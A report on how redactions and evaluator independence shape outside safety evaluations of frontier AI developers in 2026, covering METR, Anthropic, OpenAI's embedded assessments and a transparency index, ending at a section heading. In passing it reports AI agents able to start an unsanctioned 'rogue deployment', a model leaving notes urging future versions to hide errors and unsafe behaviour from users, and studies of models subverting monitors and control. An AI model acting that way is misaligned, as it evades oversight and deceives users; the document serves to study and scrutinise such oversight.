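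The last reason, reputation, does not justify any omission. A developer may correct errors, publish a reply, and ask an evaluator to drop a claim that the evidence does not support, but it should not be able to remove a sound finding because customers or investors would dislike it. No developer will give embarrassment as its reason, so the difficulty is recognising when it is the real reason behind the stated one. Companies do sometimes publish awkward facts about themselves. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) and raised one of its risk ratings for past months as a result, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

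The Canadian institute lists dangerous material, attack methods and test questions as examples of what to withhold, but not trade secrets or unreleased products. It may not have meant to reject those two, since it was writing for evaluators and they are mostly developers' concerns. But its general rule is that evaluators should publish as much as possible, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the advice as "a case for maximum transparency". The advice therefore gives little support to a developer that wants to withhold something for commercial reasons.

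### What a gap in a report tells the reader

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a seller who can prove a product's quality may gain nothing by hiding it. Suppose every developer's model receives a safety score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. A developer can keep its score secret but cannot lie about it. If readers assume that a silent developer has the average score of 50, every developer with more than 50 will publish. Those still silent then average 25, so every developer with more than 25 will publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has any reason to stay silent. Readers are then right to treat silence as bad news, and developers publish without a law requiring it.

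The argument holds only if readers know that the score exists, can trust it when it is published, and draw the right conclusion when it is not. Developers must also be able to publish without harming themselves or anyone else. Evaluations of frontier models often fail this last condition, because a developer with an excellent result may have a good reason to hide part of it.

Suppose that 30 per cent of developers cannot publish, for reasons unrelated to their scores. The process now stops at a score of about 35. Developers above that score still publish, but those below it do better by staying silent, because readers cannot distinguish them from those that cannot publish, whose average score is 50. About 55 per cent of all developers end up silent, and nearly half of these are hiding a poor score.

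Redactions in a single report raise a similar problem. Suppose that 20 per cent of evaluations find something serious, and that 30 per cent need redaction for good reasons whatever they find. An honest developer redacts only those 30 per cent. A less honest one redacts them and also every serious finding. The probability that one of its redacted reports conceals a serious finding is then

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30) ≈ 0.45

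or about 45 per cent. In 1,000 evaluations, the numbers would be:

| What the developer redacts | Redacted reports | Those with a serious finding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what needs redaction | 300 | 60 | 20 per cent |
| That and every serious finding | 440 | 200 | 45 per cent |

With the honest developer, readers can infer nothing about the result from a redaction, because 20 per cent of its redacted reports contain a serious finding, the same share as for all evaluations. But readers do not know which kind of developer they are dealing with. They could count redactions over many reports, but out of ten reports the honest developer would redact about three and the other four or five, too small a difference to prove anything.

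Narrower grounds for redaction make it harder to hide serious findings. If only 5 per cent of evaluations had a good reason for redaction, a redacted report from the less honest developer would conceal a serious finding 83 per cent of the time, and readers would soon become suspicious. If every report needed some redaction, the figure would fall back to 20 per cent and the developer could hide whatever it liked. A developer that takes a broad view of its trade secrets therefore makes all its redactions, including the legitimate ones, harder to interpret.

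The evaluator has seen the full text, so if it can truthfully say in each case whether the developer cut a serious finding, readers can separate the 200 reports with serious cuts from the 240 with harmless ones. Even an evaluator that stays quiet about a quarter of the serious cases is useful. It would flag 150 reports, and 50 of the 290 redacted reports without a flag would be missing a serious finding. That is about 17 per cent, slightly below the rate for evaluations in general.

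### Saying what is missing

Meta-transparency is an evaluator's right to say publicly what it could not see, test or publish, and how that affects its conclusions. This disclosure can be very short. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum. METR had removed some details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. Sato added that none of these cuts had affected METR's conclusions. Readers who trust METR therefore need not worry about the cuts, and the disclosure did OpenAI no harm.

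Anthropic redacted much of the most important evidence from METR's assessment of the company. METR could disclose this, but it could not make up for the missing evidence. It acknowledged that the evidence allowed several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. This ambiguity makes the redactions more harmful, because a second expert who would probably have agreed with METR on clear evidence might well have reached a different conclusion here.

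A description of a redaction can also reveal the redacted information. METR found some of the cuts hard to describe clearly for this reason, according to a German translation of its statement in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, reposted on the partisan site uncutnews.ch. For example, if an evaluator wrote that it could not discuss how a developer had halved the cost of training, rivals would learn that the cost had halved. The evaluator may have to use a vaguer description, such as "evidence about training efficiency", which tells readers less about what was removed.

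If a developer's staff do not mention an internal test, the evaluator cannot report it as missing, and its list of missing evidence may look complete when it is not. Evaluators can reduce this risk by asking the developer to confirm in writing that it has disclosed all its relevant tests. The public would then at least have a statement to hold against the developer if an undisclosed test were discovered.

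### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is the best test so far of these ideas, because it involved four competing companies and METR described its terms in unusual detail. METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published the result on 19 May, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models.

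METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could use in public. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and added some information after their comments. This made METR more independent than in some earlier arrangements, where companies had required it to submit its reports for approval.

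METR's main conclusion in the report was that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. This conclusion was unwelcome, and no company could remove it. However, it concerned the industry as a whole, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so each of the four had less to worry about than if it had been singled out.

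The worst term let a company withdraw for any reason, without METR announcing it, until the company approved the use of its non-public information. The private report came before that approval, so a company could read METR's opinion of it before deciding whether to stay. Readers know that four companies finished the exercise, but they can't tell whether a fifth began it. If companies with bad private reports are more likely to leave, the published account will be too favourable, even if every sentence in it is correct. Readers cannot be suspicious of a silence they do not know about, so Grossman and Milgrom's argument does not protect them here.

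METR also had to judge which redactions to mention. It stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions it noted in the text. "Important" meant highly relevant to the conclusions about risk, which METR called a subjective judgement. Companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not list these. That seems acceptable if the claims had enough support without them, but only METR and the companies can know whether they did.

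METR was open about why it had not been tougher with the companies. Its work depends on good relations with them, and it wrote that this had influenced both the option to leave and how readily it challenged redactions. It had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. Any careful author would drop such a claim, whoever it concerned. But METR described the omission as an effect of the relationship, which is worrying because it suggests that METR might have kept an equally weak claim about somebody else.

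METR made all these admissions in a footnote. One reader commented below METR's online summary that this might be the most important part of the report, because it showed that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company did. The comment is fair, but METR deserves credit for supplying the evidence. The easiest improvement would be to publish the list of participants at the start, so that everybody would see if a company left. Fewer companies might join on those terms, which is presumably why METR did not insist on them in a pilot. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and said that future assessments needed clearer standards for disclosure.

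### Reviewing what the public cannot read

Anthropic writes its own risk reports and redacts the public versions, and METR checks the reports against material that the public cannot see. For the first review, Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions and answered its questions with further non-public evidence. METR (2025) found that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions on balance. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and again commented on what the public version left out (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). An outside reviewer who compares the two versions can tell whether the developer removed a trade secret or information about a problem.

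The review of the February 2026 report on automated research shows why someone should check the summaries too. Anthropic had surveyed some of its staff about how they used the model. METR found that the published summary counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much. A reader who sees only the summary is unlikely to catch such an error. METR wrote that, based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

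Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, so METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one of the expected revision. METR recommended that readers use the review of the original and explained the differences in an appendix. Other evaluators should do the same. Developers and evaluators normally exchange drafts, and a reader who sees only the final draft cannot tell whether the developer fixed a problem or persuaded the evaluator to stop mentioning it.

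Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, raised the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and kept the risk from automated research at "low", though with less confidence. METR published a review of the first section on 20 October and of the second on 5 November. For the second review, METR read the public report, a private version and other non-public data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". No reader of the public version could have reached that conclusion with the same confidence. This does not prove that Anthropic used redactions to mislead anyone, because Anthropic's analysis may itself have been too cautious or out of date.

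The report covered events only up to the middle of July, and the reviews appeared almost ten weeks and almost twelve weeks after it. In the meantime, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. Readers who needed to judge the company in September had to do so without the reviews, though nobody had withheld them and careful work takes time. A developer could avoid most of this delay by giving the evaluator its report some weeks before publishing it.

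### Who should decide

A developer knows best what would help its competitors and where its security is weak. It also has the most to gain from cutting material without good reason, so it should not make the final decision. Developers' public promises are not a sufficient safeguard. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, although Anthropic's position appeared to have softened within days. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions.

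If the evaluator decides alone, the developer cannot cut embarrassing findings, but secrets may leak. An evaluator may not realise that a rival could use a harmless-looking number to work out how a model was built. It may also be easier to steal from than the developer. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Publishing a secret is also irreversible, whereas a developer can later restore a passage that it should not have cut.

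This difference is a reason to let the developer block a passage temporarily while someone else decides. The agreement that Anthropic announced with METR in October partly follows this approach. It lets METR publish without prior approval and limits redactions to narrow, predefined categories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they contained. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reported that OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research similarly rules out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

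METR's right to object is valuable, but nobody can order Anthropic to restore the text. If the secret is important, the company may prefer a public complaint from its best-known evaluator to revealing it. A real appeal would need a neutral person or small panel to read the disputed passage, hear both sides, and make a binding decision within perhaps two weeks. The reviewers would need technical knowledge, good security and no financial interest in the result. Such people are scarce, but reviewing only disputed passages would require far fewer of them than an evaluation does.

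A regulator or a board could instead receive the complete report, regardless of what the public gets. The Canadian institute recommends something similar, with different amounts of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. The details of a jailbreak would go to the developer and to a government institute, while the public would get only a general description. This arrangement suits dangerous information particularly well, because a government can act on the information without publishing it.

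A company's own board is a weaker choice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so when the report came out. Board members may read a full report and be sincerely concerned, but outsiders cannot tell whether they acted on their concerns.

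Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but this comparison is an argument against heavy redaction. Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, but their regulator can order the bank to change. METR cannot give such orders, and its influence comes almost entirely from what it can publish. The public needs to see more of a finding when the evaluator or regulator has less power to act on it.

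The best arrangement available now would combine these powers. The developer would propose cuts on a short list of agreed grounds, the evaluator could challenge them, and a neutral panel would quickly settle any dispute. A government institute would receive the full text, including anything the law let the developer cut from the public version. The evaluator alone would decide the conclusions. None of this needs new legislation, but a developer could refuse to agree to it.

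### A test for an omission

Whoever decides can use five questions to judge whether an omission is justified:

1. What specific harm would publication cause, other than embarrassment to the developer?
2. Is there a smaller cut, a codename or a range of values that would prevent the same harm?
3. On what date, or after what event, will the developer publish the missing part?
4. Has someone outside the developer read the full text and been free to object publicly?
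5. Do readers know that something is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it?

UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is an easy case for leaving out details. A full description of the attack would help criminals, and readers can learn that it worked without knowing how. The details could be published once the attack no longer works on any model in use.

The option for a company to withdraw from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* without public notice fails the test. Disclosing a withdrawal need not reveal any secret. Concealing it would protect the company only from embarrassment, and readers would not know that anything was missing.

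Anthropic's redactions in November fall between these two. McCandlish named a specific harm, and METR had seen the evidence and told readers how much the conclusions depended on it. But McCandlish gave no publication date, saying only that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons, and outsiders can't tell whether redacting less would have been enough. Anthropic could address both problems by publishing each redacted passage as soon as competitors are known to use the same methods, and by letting a neutral reader check the passages that remain redacted.

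## How independent were the evaluations inside OpenAI in 2026?

Outside researchers worked inside OpenAI at least twice in the summer of 2026, and in November the company agreed to let in staff from four organisations. In September, its chief executive had promised outsiders far more access than either group received.

### The promises of September

Dario Amodei called for evaluators to publish "without editorial control" and pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators with the access of an employee. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access", according to thezvi. A few days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported.

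An evaluator needs enough access to have something to report, and the freedom to publish so that people outside the company can learn what it finds. Neither company had worked out the details. When Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator that month, it had not yet decided what Faculty could see or how it would report.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on 22 September that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and that it wanted time to fix problems before the assessors published. OpenAI also said that the two sides should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It said assessors should control their findings while the company protects sensitive information.

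Most of this is sensible, and a delay for repairs is normal when researchers find a security flaw. But a scope agreed in advance doesn't quite match "employee-like access", because an employee who notices something odd in a training log can usually open the next file or ask a colleague without renegotiating a contract.

### The October negotiations

In early October the two companies were still negotiating for strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' reports, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to competitors. Both were seeking valuations in the trillions of dollars and might soon go public, so a leak could be very expensive.

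Anthropic disputed part of this account. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The account depends on unnamed sources, but neither company denied it outright. OpenAI's answer also leaves it room for a good deal of control, because nearly everything an evaluator sees inside a company is confidential in some sense. If OpenAI defined confidential information broadly enough, it could decide most of what a report contains without asking to approve the whole report. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even when nobody says so.

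### The Hugging Face investigation

After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine what its agents had done.

The researchers were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data and told the company about them. A more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit. If the researchers had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from an incomplete record. There is no public evidence that OpenAI deliberately withheld the transcripts, and a company dealing with a breach may take weeks to find out what records it has. But outsiders can ask for missing data only if the data they have makes them suspect it exists.

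Even six days on site gave the three researchers at most 18 working days between them. They had far more material than they could read, and wrote that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Mother Jones quoted both admissions and concluded that this was not a complete study. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, in a case OpenAI contests, but both admissions came from the researchers themselves.

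OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said that they had also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. This wording seems to allow that the redacted information was important. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI had eventually given them. They also acknowledged that their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report had been influenced by the worry that a developer might be deterred from inviting outsiders in after its next serious incident.

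METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI was fairly independent. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI dictated the findings, and METR takes no payment for its evaluations. But METR and Redwood had a reason to be gentle, and said so. They were worried about the whole practice of outside investigation, whereas evaluators usually worry about losing their own access. Their concern was more public-spirited, but it could soften a report just as much.

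The METR and Redwood report's method was weaker because the researchers depended on OpenAI for the records and on AI agents to read them. However, they were unusually open about the report's limits. Readers who know about the redactions, the edits and the motive can allow for some softening, but they can hardly tell how much the changes to emphasis and tone mattered. METR and Redwood could have solved this by also publishing the draft that OpenAI first saw, without the confidential passages.

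### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Their two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, which the non-profits called "a deep level of access". CNA reported that the researchers were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. The companies' idea of watching embedded evaluators at work, raised in the October talks, was therefore not new.

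OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the work ended, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information even from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

Keeping the details of the weaknesses secret was reasonable. The ban on disclosing redactions is much harder to defend, since telling readers that OpenAI has removed two paragraphs reveals nothing dangerous. The ban also contradicts OpenAI's statement to Reuters earlier that month that evaluators could disclose major redactions. OpenAI may have agreed the terms of the review before it adopted that practice, but it could have waived the ban when the summary came out.

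The two researchers seem to have been free enough to do demanding technical work, so the method was probably the best part of the arrangement. However, they assessed the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. OpenAI later told them it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The review was useful to OpenAI, but outsiders can learn little from the summary about how well the company now monitors its agents.

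### Four agreements in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on scope, security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Commentators disagree about how voluntary the agreements were. thezvi wrote that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, while ITPro thought political pressure had forced the company to act, because OpenAI said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord. This affects how long the access will last, since OpenAI could more easily end an arrangement it had entered freely.

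Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, according to OpenAI's own published findings, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will use its own software to monitor and debug training runs.

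In the table, the terms for Apollo and Transluce come mainly from their own announcements, and those for METR and Goodfire mainly from OpenAI's. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. A dash marks a term that is unconfirmed but may still be in the agreement.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, with six staff | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
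| Scope | Four claims about subversion by models | Misaligned behaviour in one training run; a monitoring assessment still under discussion | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring, debugging and alignment during training |
| Access | Relevant code, training data, models' reasoning and rewards, checkpoints | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records | A handful of models and their reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Internal models, through Goodfire's platform |
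| Payment | — | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace | — |
| Approval of staff by OpenAI | — | — | Required | — |
| Contact with employees | People OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | — | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available | Works for and with OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but no finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
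| Unreleased models | Included | Checkpoints from the chosen run | At least one included, but no results published | Included |
| Appeal | OpenAI's dispute protocol | OpenAI's dispute protocol | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee | OpenAI's dispute protocol |
| Who sees the full text | — | — | The board committee | — |

### Ties to OpenAI

Transluce is the easiest of the four to assess because it published its terms in the most detail. It works unpaid, and it says OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to check people before showing them its source code, and checking for conflicts may make the assessment more credible. But OpenAI could use "confidentiality" to reject someone whose earlier work had embarrassed it. Transluce could reduce this risk by reporting how many people OpenAI rejected and on which of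 the three grounds.

Apollo Research has done a lot of research with OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists joint work on stress-testing OpenAI's training against scheming, on how models behave when they know they are being tested, and on models that come to favour whatever their grader prefers. Apollo's staff therefore know the subject and OpenAI's methods well. But if they now judge training techniques they helped to test, they will partly be reviewing their own work, and finding a problem they missed earlier would embarrass them as well as OpenAI.

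METR is the most financially independent evaluator, but this is its third piece of work inside OpenAI since July. Its staff will have got to know the people they work with, and METR would lose a lot if OpenAI stopped inviting it. METR has been willing to disagree publicly with Anthropic, another developer it works with closely, which is a reason to think it can resist the pressure to go easy on OpenAI.

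Goodfire should not be called independent in this role. OpenAI says that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down because it believed it could do more good on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that helps debug a model in training would still be a poor judge of whether the finished model is safe. Interpretability experts may well do more for safety as contractors to OpenAI than as evaluators of its models.

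### What they may investigate

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Precise claims are a good starting point because evidence can refute them. But the second and third are hard to confirm because that requires showing that something doesn't happen.

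Suppose that Apollo reads *n* randomly chosen transcripts of internal use and finds no attempt at subversion. The highest rate of attempts, *p*, that would still be compatible with this result at the 95 per cent level is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If Apollo read 3,000 transcripts and found no attempts, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, if OpenAI's staff had used the models a million times in that period, there could have been about 1,000 attempts that Apollo never saw. The calculation also assumes that Apollo would recognise an attempt when it read one, which is uncertain while it is still testing the fourth claim. To do better than a random sample, Apollo will have to search where attempts are most likely, so it matters which records it can choose from. UA.News reports that OpenAI limits access to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods.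 OpenAI may also withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would compromise intellectual property, but not merely because the information could be unfavourable.

METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. OpenAI says that METR will set its own priorities in examining the chosen training run and can revise its searches and experiments as it goes, so it can follow up surprises within that run. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed in October. METR had written that an outside team would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. It had also wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

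The broader survey would be better for finding unknown problems, but the smaller task has some advantages. Three researchers with six days had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records of one incident, so a survey of the whole company might have been shallow. Starting with the largest run also makes sense if new problems are most likely to appear there, but METR cannot check this assumption because it cannot compare the chosen run with the others.

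Transluce's subject is narrower still, but if OpenAI's tests miss a common kind of deception, the company's safety claims about many models may be wrong. Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests on the models, so it does not have to take OpenAI's word for what a good test would find. It will also publish what further access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse.

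None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, which thezvi regards as an evaluator's primary function. That is debatable, but the omission is serious. If Apollo found OpenAI's safeguards adequate on paper, the public would still not know whether staff had switched them off to meet a deadline. An evaluator can learn this only from the company's records and staff.

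### What they may publish

Apollo plans two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on the remaining three claims. It can describe how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and can list the questions it could not answer. It considers this meta-transparency an essential part of the pilot.

The rule on conversations with employees is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish information from them unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. If OpenAI has withheld those logs, Apollo has to ask for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but presumably it cannot reveal what the engineer said.

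There is a fair reason for the rule, since engineers can be mistaken and a rumour would look like a finding if Apollo published it. But an ordinary report could deal with this by describing the claim as unconfirmed and including OpenAI's reply. When Apollo requests an attestation, OpenAI also learns what somebody has been saying, and it may easily guess who, because it authorises Apollo's contacts. Apollo could partly protect employees by requesting attestations in batches that include facts it learned from documents.

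Transluce has editorial control of its report and can say whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but OpenAI will not let it publish results on internal-only models. If, for example, an OpenAI test for deception caught 90 per cent of the lies told by a released model but only 40 per cent of those told by a more capable internal one, the public would read only the first result and might conclude that the test works well. It is unclear whether Transluce could warn readers that the internal result was worse.

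This is the worst term in any of the four agreements. In September Apollo Research argued that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. If Apollo is right, the restriction hides the results that matter most. OpenAI could give unreleased models codenames, as Anthropic did for METR's assessment, or let Transluce publish the withheld results once a model comes out.

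The complete findings will at least go beyond OpenAI's management, to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after OpenAI's executives have considered them. This is a safeguard against a manager who wants to bury a result, but it is less useful against a decision that the organisation as a whole wants, because the committee is part of that organisation.

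METR and Goodfire will be able to publish once OpenAI has redacted confidential information. How much METR can publish depends heavily on how OpenAI defines "confidential", since almost everything about its largest training run could qualify. Goodfire has promised to share what it learns as the work progresses. That could help other researchers, but Goodfire could share many lessons about debugging without saying how safe the model is.

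These judgements concern the terms of the agreements, because the work has barely begun. Transluce's six weeks run from early December to about mid-January 2027, and Apollo announced no start date for its four months. The agreements may turn out better or worse in practice, depending on how often OpenAI uses the powers it kept.

### The dismissed researchers and OpenAI's reply

The announcement disappointed many safety researchers, mainly because of Altman's promise in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.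 None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

An evaluator would probably learn more about a company's safety culture from its Slack messages than from model tests. But access to those messages would also expose private conversations and unrelated business secrets, so OpenAI has some reason to refuse unlimited access. It could still let evaluators search particular channels, such as those where staff discuss incidents. To its credit, Transluce has said that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

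Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed made the sharpest criticism. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether that was justified.

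The researchers' statements are mostly about Altman's public promise. Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why the talks were happening at all, since Altman had already committed the company, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get real employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

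The three may have broken a rule about confidential information, and OpenAI may also be retreating from its promise. The former employees have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also watched the negotiations from inside, and the published terms support what they say about access. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who speak to evaluators now know that OpenAI has dismissed colleagues over an outside safety collaboration, and some will probably say less, even to a person on the approved list.

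OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish best practice. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and can obtain statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

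Some of this is persuasive. Six people had four months to study checkpoints, training data and the models' reasoning, which is far more than outsiders usually get, and even critics such as the policy advocate Nathan Calvin accept that the collaborations are a reasonable first step. The point about standards is weaker, because OpenAI already had a list of what evaluators needed and an example to follow. The evaluators' open letter had described the necessary access in September, and Anthropic agreed in October to give METR access like an employee's. OpenAI would have been more convincing if it had said that it had decided to start smaller than Altman had promised, and given a date for the rest.

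The agreement with Transluce comes closest to setting a date. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models, deeper access to the alignment tests, and information on how test results influence release decisions. They have not settled the details, so Transluce can still ask for the right to publish what it finds about internal models.

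## How should a transparency score treat withheld results?

Many more readers will look at a published transparency score than will compare four contracts to find out what an evaluator may say. Whoever compiles the score has to decide how to treat a developer that withholds part of an outside evaluation. If the compiler deducts a point for every omission, a developer that keeps the wording of a jailbreak secret loses as much as one that hides a bad result. But every developer will give a reason for withholding if any reason is enough to avoid the deduction.

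The best-known score of this kind is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, so the term covers frontier models and many weaker ones.

### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself (including its risks), and 36 its distribution and use. Each indicator comes with notes on what earns the point and an example of a good answer. Disclosing how outsiders tested a model for dangerous capabilities therefore counts as much as disclosing how much water its training used.

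In 2023 the index team gathered public information itself and sent its scores to the companies, which could contest them. Since 2024 it has asked companies to write their own reports addressing the indicators, and it discusses these with them before publishing. In 2025 it contacted 23 companies, and only seven wrote reports. The team prepared reports on six others, including Anthropic, with help from an AI agent whose findings it checked by hand.

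The scorers face questions of independence too. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google, one of the companies scored, in October 2025. The paper discloses this and says that the scores were final by then and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

The 13 companies averaged just under 41 points in 2025, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, and Anthropic's by 5.

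The fall in the average exaggerates the loss of transparency. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, so a company could disclose as much as before and still lose points. The average also included four companies new to the index, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them it would have been about 49.

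No 2026 edition seems to have appeared. Wan and colleagues published their 2025 paper in a journal in 2026, which may make the scores look newer than they are. The scores cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and predate all the embedded evaluations of 2026.

### Two indicators on outside evaluators

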